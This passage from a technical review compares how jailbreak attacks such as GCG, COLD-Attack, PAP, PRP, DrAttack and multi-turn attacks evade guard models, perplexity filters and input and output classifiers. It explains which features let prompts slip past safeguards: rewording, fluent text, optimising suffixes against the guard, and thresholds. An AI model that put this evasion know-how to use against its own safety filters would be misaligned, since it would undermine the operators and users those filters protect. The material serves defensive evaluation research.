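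Secrecy protected GPT-3.5, also a closed model, even less than it protected Gemini Pro. With plain requests and the same three target models, the no-access version of PRP succeeded 82% of the time on average against GPT-3.5, compared with 64% against Gemini Pro. The attackers used open models as stand-ins, including Vicuna. Zou and colleagues also attributed GCG's good transfer to GPT-3.5 to Vicuna's close relation to ChatGPT. If they were right, a secret classifier's differences from models the attacker can download protect it more than secrecy does.

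Kanwat found that hiding a guard model's instructions didn't help either. An attacker who had to guess the question the guard model was answering did as well as one who knew it.

McKenzie and colleagues still recommend some secrecy. Their staged attack reached 71% partly because the attackers could tell which component had blocked each attempt, so they advise services to make every refusal look the same. They also advise against publicly releasing a classifier or a closely related model. A developer could make its classifier harder to imitate by training it on private data or starting from a private model. The drop from 71% to 33% suggests such measures could be worth taking, although the two versions of the attack differed in more than the attackers' access.

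## What side-by-side tests found

Nobody appears to have published a test of GCG, COLD-Attack, PAP and PRP against the same classifiers, so any comparison has to combine studies that cover two or three of them. Mangaokar and colleagues ran GCG and PAP, each with and without PRP, while Chu and colleagues ran GCG and COLD-Attack. Of the four, Wang and colleagues ran only GCG, but they tested it against 13 guardrails and alongside eight other attacks. No study seems to have tested both COLD-Attack and PAP against a classifier, so they can only be compared indirectly, through their results relative to GCG.

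### GCG and PAP behind an output filter

Mangaokar and colleagues needed baselines for PRP, so they measured how well GCG and PAP got past an output filter without its help. These are the attack success rates, with a row for requests sent without any attack:

| Target model | Attack | No filter | Llama 2 70B as filter | Vicuna 33B as filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 33B | None | 17% | 11% | 7% |
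| Vicuna 33B | GCG | 90% | 16% | 14% |
| Vicuna 33B | PAP | 88% | 64% | 52% |
| Guanaco 13B | None | 12% | 5% | 2% |
| Guanaco 13B | GCG | 88% | 21% | 14% |
| Guanaco 13B | PAP | 84% | 50% | 33% |
| Llama 2 70B | None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 70B | GCG | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 70B | PAP | 66% | 56% | 44% |

With Vicuna 33B as the target model and Llama 2 70B as the filter, GCG kept about 18% of its success (16/90) and PAP about 73% (64/88). Chance can't explain a gap this wide. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate behind the filter runs from about 10% to 24% for GCG and from 50% to 76% for PAP. PAP also kept more of its success in the three other pairings where GCG worked at all. The closest was Guanaco with Vicuna 33B as the filter, where GCG kept 16% and PAP 39%. (PAP's 33% in that pairing can't come from 50 requests, so it is either a misprint or based on a different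 number.)

Mangaokar and colleagues tested the two attacks on different sets of requests, using 100 from AdvBench for GCG and the PAP paper's smaller selection for PAP. They also assumed that the attacker couldn't read the target model's weights, so they made the GCG suffixes on smaller Vicuna and Guanaco models and transferred them. The suffixes failed completely on Llama 2 70B, so we can't use those results to judge how GCG fares against a filter. On the other two target models, transfer probably didn't put GCG at much of a disadvantage, because the suffixes worked slightly more often than PAP without the filter, and the filter received only the model's answer.

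With Llama 2 70B as the filter, GCG did little better than a plain request on Vicuna 33B. It succeeded 16% of the time and the plain request 11%, a difference that could easily be chance with 100 requests each. On Guanaco, GCG still had a clear lead, 21% to 5%.

Oddly, 11 of the 17 plain requests that succeeded against Vicuna 33B still succeeded behind the same filter (65%), a far higher share than for GCG. This may be because the refusal-phrase judge counted some harmless answers as successes, and the filter was right to pass them. The judge may have made the same mistake with PAP's rewrites, so PAP's 73% probably overstates the share of harmful answers the filter missed.

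The choice of filter mattered as much as the choice of attack. With GPT-3.5 as the filter, PAP's success on Vicuna 33B fell to 12%, below the 16% GCG reached with Llama 2 70B as the filter. Mangaokar and colleagues didn't test GCG alone against GPT-3.5, so we can't tell from these tests whether PAP would have kept its lead over GCG.

Google's Gemini Pro and Llama 2 70B let through most of the PAP answers that GPT-3.5 stopped, but the three filters were about equally strict with plain requests. On three target models with little or no safety training, plain requests succeeded 13% of the time on average with GPT-3.5 as the filter, 11% with Llama 2 70B and 9% with Gemini Pro. These results suggest that GPT-3.5 did not simply block more of everything. An operator who tested the filters only on plain requests would have missed the difference on PAP.

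Llama Guard was trained for moderation, but it let through more answers to plain requests than any other filter. With no filter, the same three target models answered 57% to 99% of these requests. Llama Guard let through about half of those answers on each model, while Llama 2 70B let through 8% to 22%. Llama Guard may also have blocked fewer harmless answers, but the experiments didn't measure that.

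### GCG and COLD-Attack behind eight defences

Chu and colleagues tested their 17 attacks against eight defences, one at a time and then all together. Seven of the eight check the prompt: three generations of Llama Guard, Prompt Guard, OpenAI Moderation, a perplexity filter, and Erase, which deletes parts of the prompt and checks what remains. The eighth, Self-Reminder, adds text to the prompt telling the target model to behave responsibly, rather than classifying the prompt.

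Here, GCG and COLD-Attack started from the same 160 questions and ran on the same five open chat models, and the same judge scored the answers. They can therefore be compared more directly than GCG and PAP can in the PRP experiments. Without any defence, GCG succeeded 57% of the time and COLD-Attack 45%. With all eight defences, GCG's rate fell to 2%, while COLD-Attack's fell only to 17%.

Self-Reminder had little effect on either attack, lowering GCG's rate to 51% and COLD-Attack's to 38%. The table below shows COLD-Attack's results against each defence. It also includes PAIR, which repeatedly revises a prompt, for comparison, although the PAIR figures are averages over eight chat models instead of five.

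| Attack success rate | COLD-Attack | PAIR |
|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 45% | 61% |
| Self-Reminder | 38% | 53% |
| Erase | 34% | 33% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 44% | 60% |
| Perplexity filter | 45% | 60% |
| Prompt Guard | 39% | 53% |
| Llama Guard | 29% | 44% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 29% | 35% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 25% | 32% |
| All eight | 17% | 17% |

The perplexity filter made no difference to COLD-Attack, as expected, since that attack is designed to write fluent text. Chu and colleagues found the filter effective against GCG and against requests translated into Zulu, which also have low probability under a language model trained mostly on English. It cut the Zulu attack's success rate from 28% to 4%.

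The three Llama Guards did best against COLD-Attack, but even the newest let it keep more than half its success. Adding the seven other defences to Llama Guard 3 lowered the rate by only another 8 points, from 25% to 17%. If each defence had stopped its usual share of attacks independently of the others, the combined rate would have been about 6%:

45% × (38/45) × (34/45) × (44/45) × (45/45) × (39/45) × (29/45) × (29/45) × (25/45) ≈ 5.6%

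The actual rate was three times as high, so the defences must often have missed the same prompts. Three of the defences are versions of one product, so they are likely to share weaknesses. Some of the questions also concern subjects that content classifiers may not treat as forbidden, and these could pass all eight defences without the attack. Plain questions drew harmful answers from these five models about 40% of the time, so COLD-Attack's remaining 17% may include many questions that would have succeeded without it.

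That would not explain GCG's 2%, because GCG used the same questions. If a question was mild enough to pass every content classifier, something other than its content must have stopped the GCG version. It was most likely the perplexity filter, which reacts to the suffix whatever the question is about.

Chu and colleagues draw a different lesson from the combined test. They suggest that prompts are harder to recognise when an attack doesn't start from a known human-written jailbreak. The four attacks that still worked all start from scratch in this way: DrAttack (34%), TAP (19%), COLD-Attack (17%) and PAIR (17%). Starting from scratch may be necessary to get past a set of defences like this one, but it clearly isn't enough. GCG also does so, as does AdvPrompter, which uses a specially trained language model to write suffixes, and neither is among the four. AdvPrompter's success rate fell from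 34% to 4%.

The experiment measured bypass and attack success rates but not false positives. Eight defences that can each block a prompt will together block more harmless prompts than any one alone, so a service might find the combination unusable.

### GCG against newer guard models

Wang and colleagues made GCG prompts for Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 100 JailbreakBench requests and gave every guardrail the same prompts, so any difference between two guardrails on GCG must come from the guardrails. They also used fixed prompts for DrAttack, which splits a harmful request into fragments and has the target model put them back together.

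The other attacks in the next table, including PAIR's relative TAP, are useful as yardsticks. ActorAttack and X-Teaming are multi-turn attacks, which approach the harmful request over several messages. ActorAttack used a fixed set of 600 queries, while X-Teaming has several language models plan the conversation and adapt it to the answers. These are the bypass rates for five input filters:

| Input filter | GCG | TAP | DrAttack | ActorAttack | X-Teaming |
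|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 62% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama Guard | 39% | 46% | 84% | 96.7% | 100% |
| Prompt Guard | 8% | 94% | 94% | 99.5% | 100% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 6% | 50% | 75.7% | 98% |
| GuardReasoner | 0% | 7% | 36% | 74.0% | 96% |

GuardReasoner, a guard model that writes out its reasoning before giving a label, caught every GCG prompt. WildGuard missed two, and Llama Guard, the oldest of the three, missed 39.

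Every filter caught GCG more often than the other four attacks, so a filter's result on GCG is a poor guide to its results on other attacks. Prompt Guard is the clearest example, since GCG bypassed it only 8% of the time, while TAP and DrAttack each did so 94% of the time. WildGuard and GuardReasoner caught almost all GCG prompts, but each let through at least a third of the DrAttack prompts and about three quarters of the ActorAttack prompts.

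TAP and X-Teaming adapt as they run, so each filter faced different prompts, and an attack could keep trying prompts until one worked. Small differences between filters in their columns may reflect luck in the search.

DrAttack got 84% of its prompts past Llama Guard, but only 10% of attempts succeeded, the same as with no guardrail. Llama-3-8B resisted most of these attacks on its own. Only 13% of GCG attempts succeeded without a guardrail, so the guardrails had 13 successes to prevent.

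As an input filter, Llama Guard blocked 61 of the 100 GCG prompts but lowered the attack success rate only from 13% to 10%. If the target model gave the same answers with and without the filter, only 3 of the 61 blocked prompts would have drawn a harmful answer, compared with 10 of the 39 that passed. Multiplying the 39% bypass rate by the unfiltered model's 13% success rate would have predicted about 5 successes, half the actual number.

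The sample is very small. If 10 of 13 successful attacks survive a filter, the true share could be anywhere from about 50% to 92%. But the pattern makes sense, because Llama 3 is also likely to refuse a request worded plainly enough for Llama Guard to recognise as harmful.

### The same classifier as an input and an output filter

Wang and colleagues ran Llama Guard, WildGuard and GuardReasoner as both input and output filters. The output filters received the prompt as well as the answer, unlike those in the PRP experiments.

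Averaged over all nine attacks, Llama Guard's bypass rate was 70.4% as an input filter and 22.5% as an output filter. These figures aren't comparable, because Wang and colleagues leave the target model's refusals out of the count only for output filters. This is why the bypass rate equals the attack success rate in all their results for output filters.

Attack success rates don't have this problem:

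| Classifier | Position | GCG | TAP | DrAttack | ActorAttack | Average of nine attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 13% | 13% | 10% | 22.7% | 23.7% |
| Llama Guard | Input | 10% | 14% | 10% | 22.0% | 22.7% |
| Llama Guard | Output | 9% | 15% | 9% | 22.3% | 22.5% |
| WildGuard | Input | 2% | 3% | 8% | 15.0% | 14.3% |
| WildGuard | Output | 5% | 6% | 6% | 14.8% | 15.8% |
| GuardReasoner | Input | 0% | 3% | 8% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
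| GuardReasoner | Output | 4% | 5% | 3% | 10.7% | 14.1% |

The averages for input and output filtering now differ by at most 1.5 points, so the choice of classifier mattered much more than its position. WildGuard and GuardReasoner did slightly better against GCG and TAP as input filters, and slightly better against DrAttack as output filters. We would expect this if DrAttack's fragments hide the request but the answer puts it back together. However, most of these gaps are two to five requests out of 100, so they are weak evidence. TAP succeeded more often with Llama Guard than with no classifier, which shows how much an adaptive attack's results can vary between runs.

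Wang and colleagues found that GuardReasoner's output version had the lowest average bypass rate of all the guardrails, 14.1%, but not the lowest attack success rate. They suggest that it may mostly catch what the target model would have refused anyway. A simpler explanation is that their way of counting bypasses gives every output version an advantage.

WildGuard blocked more than 10% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts as an input filter, and fewer than 5% as an output filter. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the extra context, since a filter that receives the answer can detect that an alarming question led to a harmless reply. Refusals may also lower the output filter's block rate. If the target model wrongly refuses a harmless question, the output filter has nothing to block, so the mistake counts as the target model's.

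In these tests, a classifier always added more delay when it checked the target model's output than when it checked the input, because an output filter has to wait for the model's answer.

None of these three classifiers helped against X-Teaming, an attack that unfolds over several messages. It succeeded in 91% of attempts with no guardrail and in at least 91% with each classifier in either position. The output versions let through 95% or 96% of attempts, even though they read the whole exchange.

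### Later tests

Tests from 2025 and 2026 rarely used any of the four attacks against a moderation classifier. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) includes GCG and PAP among its attacks, but it studies the safety of the chat model itself. An exception is the 2026 staged-attack study by McKenzie and colleagues, in which PAP on its own never succeeded against the input and output filters.

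Shen and colleagues included GCG in their 2025 comparison of attacks, which also tested nine defences, including a perplexity filter. They generated attack prompts with one model, Llama-3.1-8B, and counted an attack as successful only if the answer received the judge's maximum score. Success rates were low by 2023 standards. The strongest attack, a random search, averaged 24% over 49 chat models, and fewer than 3% of attempts succeeded against GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, even without a defence. Adding defences typically cut the success rate against a model by a third to a half. GCG's success rate fell much more in all the filter experiments with Vicuna or Guanaco, but Shen and colleagues' figure is an average over many attacks and over defences that mostly aren't classifiers.

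*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the 2025 guardrail comparison, tested classifiers on a simulated robot controlled by GPT-4o, using 300 unsafe household instructions. It included none of the four attacks, but two that it did include work on similar principles. POEX adds a suffix optimised by gradient search on an open model, much as GCG does. A version of BadRobot rewrites the instruction in innocent-sounding words while keeping the harmful action, which loosely resembles PAP, though it doesn't try to persuade. A third attack, RoboPAIR, adapts PAIR to robots.

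The classifiers could check either the user's instruction or the robot's plan, which correspond roughly to the prompt and the answer. These are the bypass rates when they read text only:

| Classifier | What it reads | POEX suffix | BadRobot rewording | RoboPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Instruction | 56% | 67% | 15% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Plan | 44% | 48% | 41% |
| EMBGuard | Instruction | 29% | 35% | 65% |
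| EMBGuard | Plan | 36% | 43% | 35% |

Rewording got past both Llama Guard 3 Vision and EMBGuard, a classifier made for robots, more often than the suffix did, though by only 5 to 11 points. This was true wherever the classifiers were placed. RoboPAIR had the lowest bypass rate of the three attacks when Llama Guard 3 Vision checked the instruction, and the highest when EMBGuard did. The hardest attack to catch can therefore differ between two classifiers that do the same job and are tested on the same tasks.

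Bypass rates were again an incomplete measure of an attack's success. The reworded instructions got past Llama Guard 3 Vision more often than the POEX instructions but caused harm less often. Without a guardrail, the robot caused the intended harm in 53% of the POEX attempts and 32% of the rewording attempts. With the classifier checking the instruction, the rates were 33% and 25%.

Adding the robot's camera image to the text made the classifiers worse at catching attacks. When they checked the instruction, the bypass rate for POEX rose from 56% to 72% with Llama Guard 3 Vision and from 29% to 68% with EMBGuard. The paper suggests that the image may dilute the warning signs in the text.

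### The results in one table

The table below collects the main results for the four attacks, including some from earlier sections. Where a study measured an attack with and without the classifier, the table shows both rates. Kang and Li reported detection rates, so for their study the table gives the share of prompts that Llama Guard missed.

| Attack | Classifier | What it reads | Measure | Value | Study |
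|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, transferred | Llama 2 70B | Answer | Attack success | 90% → 16% | Mangaokar and colleagues, 2024 |
| PAP | Llama 2 70B | Answer | Attack success | 88% → 64% | Mangaokar and colleagues, 2024 |
| PAP | GPT-3.5 | Answer | Attack success | 88% → 12% | Mangaokar and colleagues, 2024 |
| PAP with PRP | GPT-3.5 | Answer | Attack success | 88% with the filter | Mangaokar and colleagues, 2024 |
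| GCG | Eight defences together | Prompt | Attack success | 57% → 2% | Chu and colleagues, 2024 |
| COLD-Attack | Eight defences together | Prompt | Attack success | 45% → 17% | Chu and colleagues, 2024 |
| COLD-Attack | Llama Guard | Prompt | Attack success | 45% → 29% | Chu and colleagues, 2024 |
| GCG, made on Vicuna | Llama Guard | Prompt | Bypass | 29% | Kang and Li, 2024 |
| GCG, aimed at Llama Guard | Llama Guard | Prompt | Bypass | 64% | Kang and Li, 2024 |
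| GCG | Llama Guard | Prompt | Bypass | 39% | Wang and colleagues, 2025 |
| GCG | WildGuard | Prompt | Bypass | 2% | Wang and colleagues, 2025 |
| GCG | GuardReasoner | Prompt | Bypass | 0% | Wang and colleagues, 2025 |
| GCG | Llama Guard | Prompt | Attack success | 13% → 10% | Wang and colleagues, 2025 |
| GCG | Llama Guard | Prompt and answer | Attack success | 13% → 9% | Wang and colleagues, 2025 |
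| PAP, up to 40 rewrites | Input and output filters | Prompt, then answer | Attack success | 0% with the filters | McKenzie and colleagues, 2026 |

The safest comparisons are between rows from the same study that use the same measure. The results for GCG and COLD-Attack against the eight defences give the clearest comparison of attacks, because only the attack differs. The 2025 bypass rates give an equally clear comparison of classifiers. In the PRP experiments, the three PAP results for Vicuna 33B can be compared directly with each other, but comparing GCG with PAP is less exact because the requests differed and the GCG suffixes were transferred.

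A few rough comparisons across studies are reasonable. Llama Guard missed 29% of GCG prompts in one study and 39% in another, although the requests and the models used to make the suffixes differed. Those figures agree fairly well for this field, and both are well below the 64% for suffixes aimed at Llama Guard itself. Bypass rates can't be compared with attack success rates, even for the same classifier and attack. For GCG against Llama Guard, the bypass rate was 39% and the attack success rate was 10%. McKenzie and colleagues' 0% for PAP doesn't contradict the 64% reported for PAP in 2024, since nearly everything about the two tests differed, including the requests, the judge, the filters and what the filters could read.

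GCG kept less of its success than PAP behind Llama 2 70B and less than COLD-Attack behind the eight defences, so it comes last in both tests. These results don't show how COLD-Attack and PAP compare with each other, because one test used filters that read the prompt and the other used a filter that read the answer. GCG also might not come last against a defence without a perplexity filter. Against Llama Guard alone as an input filter, GCG kept 10 of its 13 successes (77%) in the 2025 test, while COLD-Attack kept 64% in Chu and colleagues' test. However, the two studies used different questions and 13 successes are very few, so this doesn't show that GCG is better at passing Llama Guard.

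## Why evasion rates differ

Most comparisons between attacks change several things at once. For example, GCG and PAP differ in how much of the original request survives and in how natural the prompt looks, so either difference could explain a gap between their evasion rates. Experiments that change only one thing are better evidence. A few exist, although several of them use other attacks or simple text alterations instead of these four attacks.

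### Whether the harmful request stays readable

A content classifier can flag only the harmful content it recognises. Recognition is harder when a prompt rewords the original request instead of repeating it word for word, because the classifier has to infer what the user means.

The cleanest test of this comes from Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models’ Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*. They took 100 plainly harmful prompts and wrote an indirect version of each, using euphemism, metaphor or ambiguous wording. They did this by hand because automatic rewriting often changed the meaning. They then gave both versions to 15 guard models, including IBM's Granite Guardian and Google's ShieldGemma. These are the shares of harmful prompts that the guards labelled safe:

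| Guard model | Plain wording | Indirect wording |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 14% | 48% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 8% | 50% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 1% | 32% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 28% | 49% |
| Granite Guardian 3 8B | 0% | 7% |
| Average of all 15 | 7% | 30% |

The indirect versions are ordinary English and are meant to ask for the same thing, so most of the increase should come from the harm being harder to recognise. But the experiment didn't include a target model, so it doesn't show whether a chat model would have understood or answered the indirect requests.

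These results suggest that rewording alone can get many requests past an input filter. PAP also rewords requests, but the effect may be smaller because its persuasive prompts often name the subject openly and add reasons for asking, whereas euphemisms hide the subject.

Readability can't explain why a classifier misses a request that it receives in full. GCG leaves the request unchanged, yet suffixes made for chat models lowered Llama Guard's detection rate by 11 to 22 percentage points in Kang and Li's experiment. COLD-Attack's continuation form also leaves the request unchanged, but it kept far more of its success than GCG did against the eight defences in Chu and colleagues' study.

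### Whether the text looks unnatural

The perplexity filter is the most likely reason for that gap between GCG and COLD-Attack. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of prompt-based defences, predicts that if natural-sounding attacks defeat such a filter, the perplexities of attacks and harmless prompts should overlap, and the filter should detect almost nothing at any threshold. COLD-Attack fits the first prediction, since its prompts' typical perplexity is below that of some plain requests. It also fits the second at the one threshold Chu and colleagues used, where the attack's success rate was 45% with the filter in place.

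Guard models react less predictably to strange text. As a control, Bassani and Sanchez garbled 100 harmless prompts. Because the prompts were harmless, any increase in blocking must come from the way the text looks. Removing the vowels from important words made the smallest Granite Guardian 3 model block 91% of them, up from 3%. Llama Guard blocked only 2% of the same prompts.

When the harmful prompts also had their vowels removed, Granite Guardian missed none, while Llama Guard's misses rose from 14% to 46%. Strange text can therefore help one guard catch an attack and make another miss it. Llama Guard probably missed some of the additional prompts because words without vowels are harder to read, so only the harmless prompts properly separate the effect of strangeness from that of reduced readability.

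How unnatural a prompt looks also can't explain the differences between fluent attacks. In the guardrail comparison by Wang and colleagues, every TAP and X-Teaming prompt passed the perplexity filter, but WildGuard let through 6% of the TAP prompts and 98% of the X-Teaming ones. In the PRP experiments, PAP did much better behind some output filters than others, and the look of its prompts can't be the reason because those filters received only the answer.

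### Which model the attacker optimised against

An optimised prompt exploits quirks of the model that the attacker used in the search. Another model may share some of them, but usually not all. Kang and Li's experiment isolates this cause well because it varied only the model that the suffix targeted, keeping the requests and search method the same. Suffixes made for Llama Guard lowered its detection rate more than twice as much as suffixes made for chat models did.

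Bassani and Sanchez also ran GCG against each of their guards, and suffixes of four tokens got at least 81% of the harmful prompts past each guard. The small Granite Guardian model, which had blocked nearly all the harmless prompts without vowels, let through all 100 harmful prompts with these suffixes. Optimizing a suffix against a guard can evidently overcome the guard's tendency to block strange text.

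This cause explains little of the difference between GCG, COLD-Attack and PAP, because attackers normally aim all three at the target model. It also doesn't explain why OpenAI Moderation's detection rate fell by about the same amount whichever model the suffix was meant to attack.

Tuning an attack to a model does not always help it evade the same model used as a filter. Zeng and colleagues trained PAP's rewriting model on prompts that had succeeded against GPT-3.5. But when Mangaokar and colleagues later used GPT-3.5 as an output filter, it stopped more PAP attacks than the other filters did. The persuasion had been tuned to get answers from GPT-3.5, and as a filter GPT-3.5 received only another model's answer.

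### What the classifier reads

An input filter classifies the disguised prompt, while an output filter classifies the answer, where the disguise may be gone. If it is, jailbreaks should make a classifier less reliable on prompts than on answers.

Liu and colleagues tested this with expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy. They sorted predictions into 15 groups by confidence and gave larger groups more weight:

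ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Here n_m is the number of predictions in group m and N is the total. Suppose a guard makes 80 predictions with 95% confidence, of which 60% are correct, and 20 with 55% confidence, of which half are correct. Its calibration error is 0.8 × 35 + 0.2 × 5 = 29 percentage points.

The jailbreak test used 602 prompts and answers from HarmBench's validation data, which includes several attacks, including GCG. The table gives the errors in percentage points and compares them with the averages on ordinary benchmarks. The two Aegis guards are Nvidia's versions of Llama Guard, and the last three classifiers judge only answers.

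| Guard model | Ordinary prompts | Ordinary answers | Jailbreak prompts | Answers to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5 | 22.7 | 69.3 | 30.8 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9 | 23.2 | 59.6 | 24.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1 | 24.0 | 46.2 | 20.8 |
| Aegis Defensive | 22.7 | 26.1 | 40.4 | 21.5 |
| Aegis Permissive | 22.0 | 19.4 | 54.4 | 12.1 |
| WildGuard | 14.4 | 18.8 | 34.9 | 13.1 |
| HarmBench, Llama 2 version | – | 28.0 | – | 27.1 |
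| HarmBench, Mistral version | – | 17.8 | – | 19.8 |
| MD-Judge | – | 11.4 | – | 12.9 |

On ordinary benchmarks, the six guards that can judge both prompts and answers have average errors of about 21 points for prompts and 22 for answers. On jailbreaks, the averages are 51 for prompts and 20 for answers. (The paper's own average of 54.0 for jailbreak prompts leaves out WildGuard.) Jailbreaks made the guards' confidence in their labels much less reliable for prompts, but on average made little difference for answers. This would be expected if most of the disguise is in the prompt.

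A calibration error isn't a bypass rate, though, and the test pools the attacks, so it gives no separate figure for any of them.

Many output filters read the prompt as well as the answer, so a jailbreak prompt might mislead them. Liu and colleagues tested nine guards on two sets of nearly identical answers, one paired with the plain requests and the other with the jailbreak prompts. The jailbreak prompts had no consistent effect on calibration. The average calibration error was 19.8 points with the plain requests and 20.3 with the jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard's error rose from 23.2 to 30.8, but Llama Guard 3's fell from 27.2 to 20.8.

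The prompt can still influence the label when a filter is supposed to judge the answer. Liu and colleagues gave three generations of Llama Guard a blank answer, which can't be harmful, after 100 harmless prompts and 100 harmful ones. On average, Llama Guard 3 gave the blank answer a 63% probability of being safe after a harmless prompt and 16% after a harmful one. The two older versions behaved similarly. A prompt that looks harmless might therefore help a harmful answer pass the filter. The blank answer is an extreme case, though, because a real answer gives the filter much more to judge.

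Position has made less difference in practice than these results might suggest. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, the choice of classifier mattered much more.

An output filter's results also depend on which model wrote the answers. On answers to jailbreaks, Llama Guard's F1 score ranged from 44% for answers by Llama 2 to 75% for those by Koala, another early open model. WildGuard's ranged from 80% to 95%. Each group contained only 33 to 69 answers, so the figures are rough. Still, two studies of the same attack and output filter could get different evasion rates because they used different target models.

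### Where the threshold lies

An operator can change the bypass rate by moving the threshold, without changing the classifier or the attack. The size of the change depends on how many attempts score between the old and new thresholds.

*Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) describes a small input filter that converts a prompt into 384 numbers representing its meaning, then estimates the probability that it is harmful. At the default threshold of 0.25, the filter caught all 60 GCG-style prompts and none of the 60 DrAttack prompts. The GCG-style prompts averaged a score of 0.79, and the DrAttack prompts 0.05. Lowering the threshold to 0.03 caught all 120, reportedly with no false alarms among 2,000 harmless prompts.

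| Threshold | DrAttack prompts missed | Harmful prompts missed in the general test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0% | 1.3% |
| 0.04 | 25% | 1.9% |
| 0.05 | 42% | 2.4% |
| 0.06 | 67% | 3.0% |
| 0.07 | 100% | 3.5% |
| 0.25 | 100% | 4.1% |

The general test alone gives an operator little reason to prefer 0.03 to 0.07, but the choice determines whether the filter catches all of the DrAttack prompts or none.

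The sample size is a smaller problem than it may seem. If the prompts were independent, catching 60 out of 60 would be compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 94%, and no false alarms in 2,000 with a true false positive rate as high as about 0.2%. But the DrAttack prompts scored so alike that they probably resemble one another, so they provide much less evidence than 60 independent prompts would. Ahmed and colleagues also appear to have chosen the 0.03 threshold by looking at these same prompts. They needed to test it on a second set that they had not used to choose it.

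The attacks may not be typical either. Ahmed and colleagues describe the DrAttack prompts as harmful requests inside research or educational scenarios. That sounds closer to PAP than to DrAttack as used elsewhere, which works by splitting and reassembling the prompt. They also describe the GCG-style suffixes as noise such as repeated punctuation, and it isn't clear that a gradient search produced them.

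Some of the published figures contradict one another. Ahmed and colleagues write that most DrAttack prompts scored between 0.019 and 0.023. A threshold of 0.03 would miss those prompts, but the miss rates in the table imply scores between 0.03 and 0.07. That range fits the reported average of 0.05, so the lower range is probably wrong.

The bigger problem with the false alarm claim is that it doesn't fit the results of the general test. On 2,568 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts, Reflex-Guard had a recall of 95.9% and a precision of 95.2% at the 0.25 threshold, which implies about 124 false alarms. Lowering the threshold can't reduce that number. Yet Ahmed and colleagues give 0.027 as the highest score of any harmless prompt, and both results can't be true of the same 2,000 prompts. The experiment illustrates how a threshold can reverse a result, but it isn't good evidence that 0.03 is a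 safe setting.

Liu and colleagues' results contain better evidence about established guards, although they were studying calibration. They gave each guard a blank prompt to find its bias when it has nothing to judge. Llama Guard 2 gave the blank prompt a 98.9% probability of being safe. One of their corrections divides the probability of each label by its probability for the blank prompt. Let u be the probability of "unsafe" for a real prompt, and b the probability of "unsafe" for the blank one. The corrected label is "unsafe" when:

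u / b > (1 − u) / (1 − b)

This simplifies to u > b. In effect, the correction moves the threshold from 0.5 to b, which is 0.011 for Llama Guard 2.

The correction lowered the effective threshold of five of the six guards that can judge prompts, and their calibration error on jailbreak prompts fell. For Llama Guard 2 it fell from 59.6 to 35.0 points. For Aegis Defensive, the sixth guard, the threshold rose to about 0.71 and the error rose from 40.4 to 54.5. A threshold effect would produce this pattern on a set made up of attacks, where labelling more prompts unsafe is usually right. On OpenAI's moderation data, where 69% of the prompts are harmless, the correction raised Llama Guard 2's error from 13.7 to 39.4. The correction changes the confidence scores as well as the labels, so these errors don't translate directly into detection rates.

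A threshold can't explain why two attacks get different scores from the same classifier. Ahmed and colleagues suggest an explanation that again depends on how readable the request is: the plain request dominates Reflex-Guard's representation of a GCG prompt, while the innocent-looking frame of a DrAttack prompt moves its representation closer to that of harmless text. Small changes to the threshold may also have little effect on guards such as Llama Guard and WildGuard, because most of their predictions are so confident that few scores lie near the middle.

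### Whether the answer is less harmful

An attack may also get past an output filter because the answer isn't very harmful. If the target model replies with generalities or gets the facts wrong, the filter may be right to pass the answer, even though the study counts it as an evasion.

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tested 37 jailbreaks on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B, using 313 harmful requests. The StrongREJECT judge combines its refusal check (1 for a refusal, 0 otherwise) and its two ratings, each between 0 and 1, into one score:

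score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Most jailbreaks scored much lower than their original papers suggest. Souly and colleagues suspected that the attacks made the models less capable. Refusals could also lower the average, so the team ran two tests in which refusals shouldn't matter. In one, they sent the jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model trained to undo its safety training, so a worse answer had to reflect lost ability. In the other, they gave GPT-4o 171 harmless exam questions with the jailbreaks applied. In both tests, the jailbreaks that best overcame refusals tended to lower answer quality the most.

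StrongREJECT names PAP and PAIR as the most effective of the 37 methods and calls them "genuinely effective". Its judge compared each answer with the original harmful request instead of the persuasive rewrite, so an answer to a much milder question should have lost points. This is evidence against the idea that PAP succeeds mainly by drawing harmless answers. The paper also tested whether the same 37 methods make a model less capable, but its discussion of those tests gives no separate result for PAP.

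HarmBench's results suggest the opposite. Zephyr 7B, which has little safety training, complied with PAP's rewrites far less often than with the plain requests. But a better rewriting model might have preserved more of the harmful content.

*The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) measures the loss with questions that have known answers. Its authors trained or instructed models to refuse harmless questions, then used jailbreaks to get answers and checked whether they were correct. They counted only the attempts that overcame the refusal:

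jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy after a successful jailbreak) / normal accuracy

A model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 60% after a jailbreak has a tax of 25%. The tax ranged from almost nothing for some attacks to more than 90% for PAIR and TAP. Those two are the closest to PAP in that study, because they also use a language model to rewrite the request.

This seems to conflict with Souly and colleagues' high opinion of PAIR because the two studies measure different things. An answer can be specific and convincing but wrong. Rewriting can also change an exam question enough that a correct answer to the new version is wrong for the original. Similar changes to a request for general instructions may matter less. PAP could have either problem, so its answers may be inaccurate even if they get a high StrongREJECT score.

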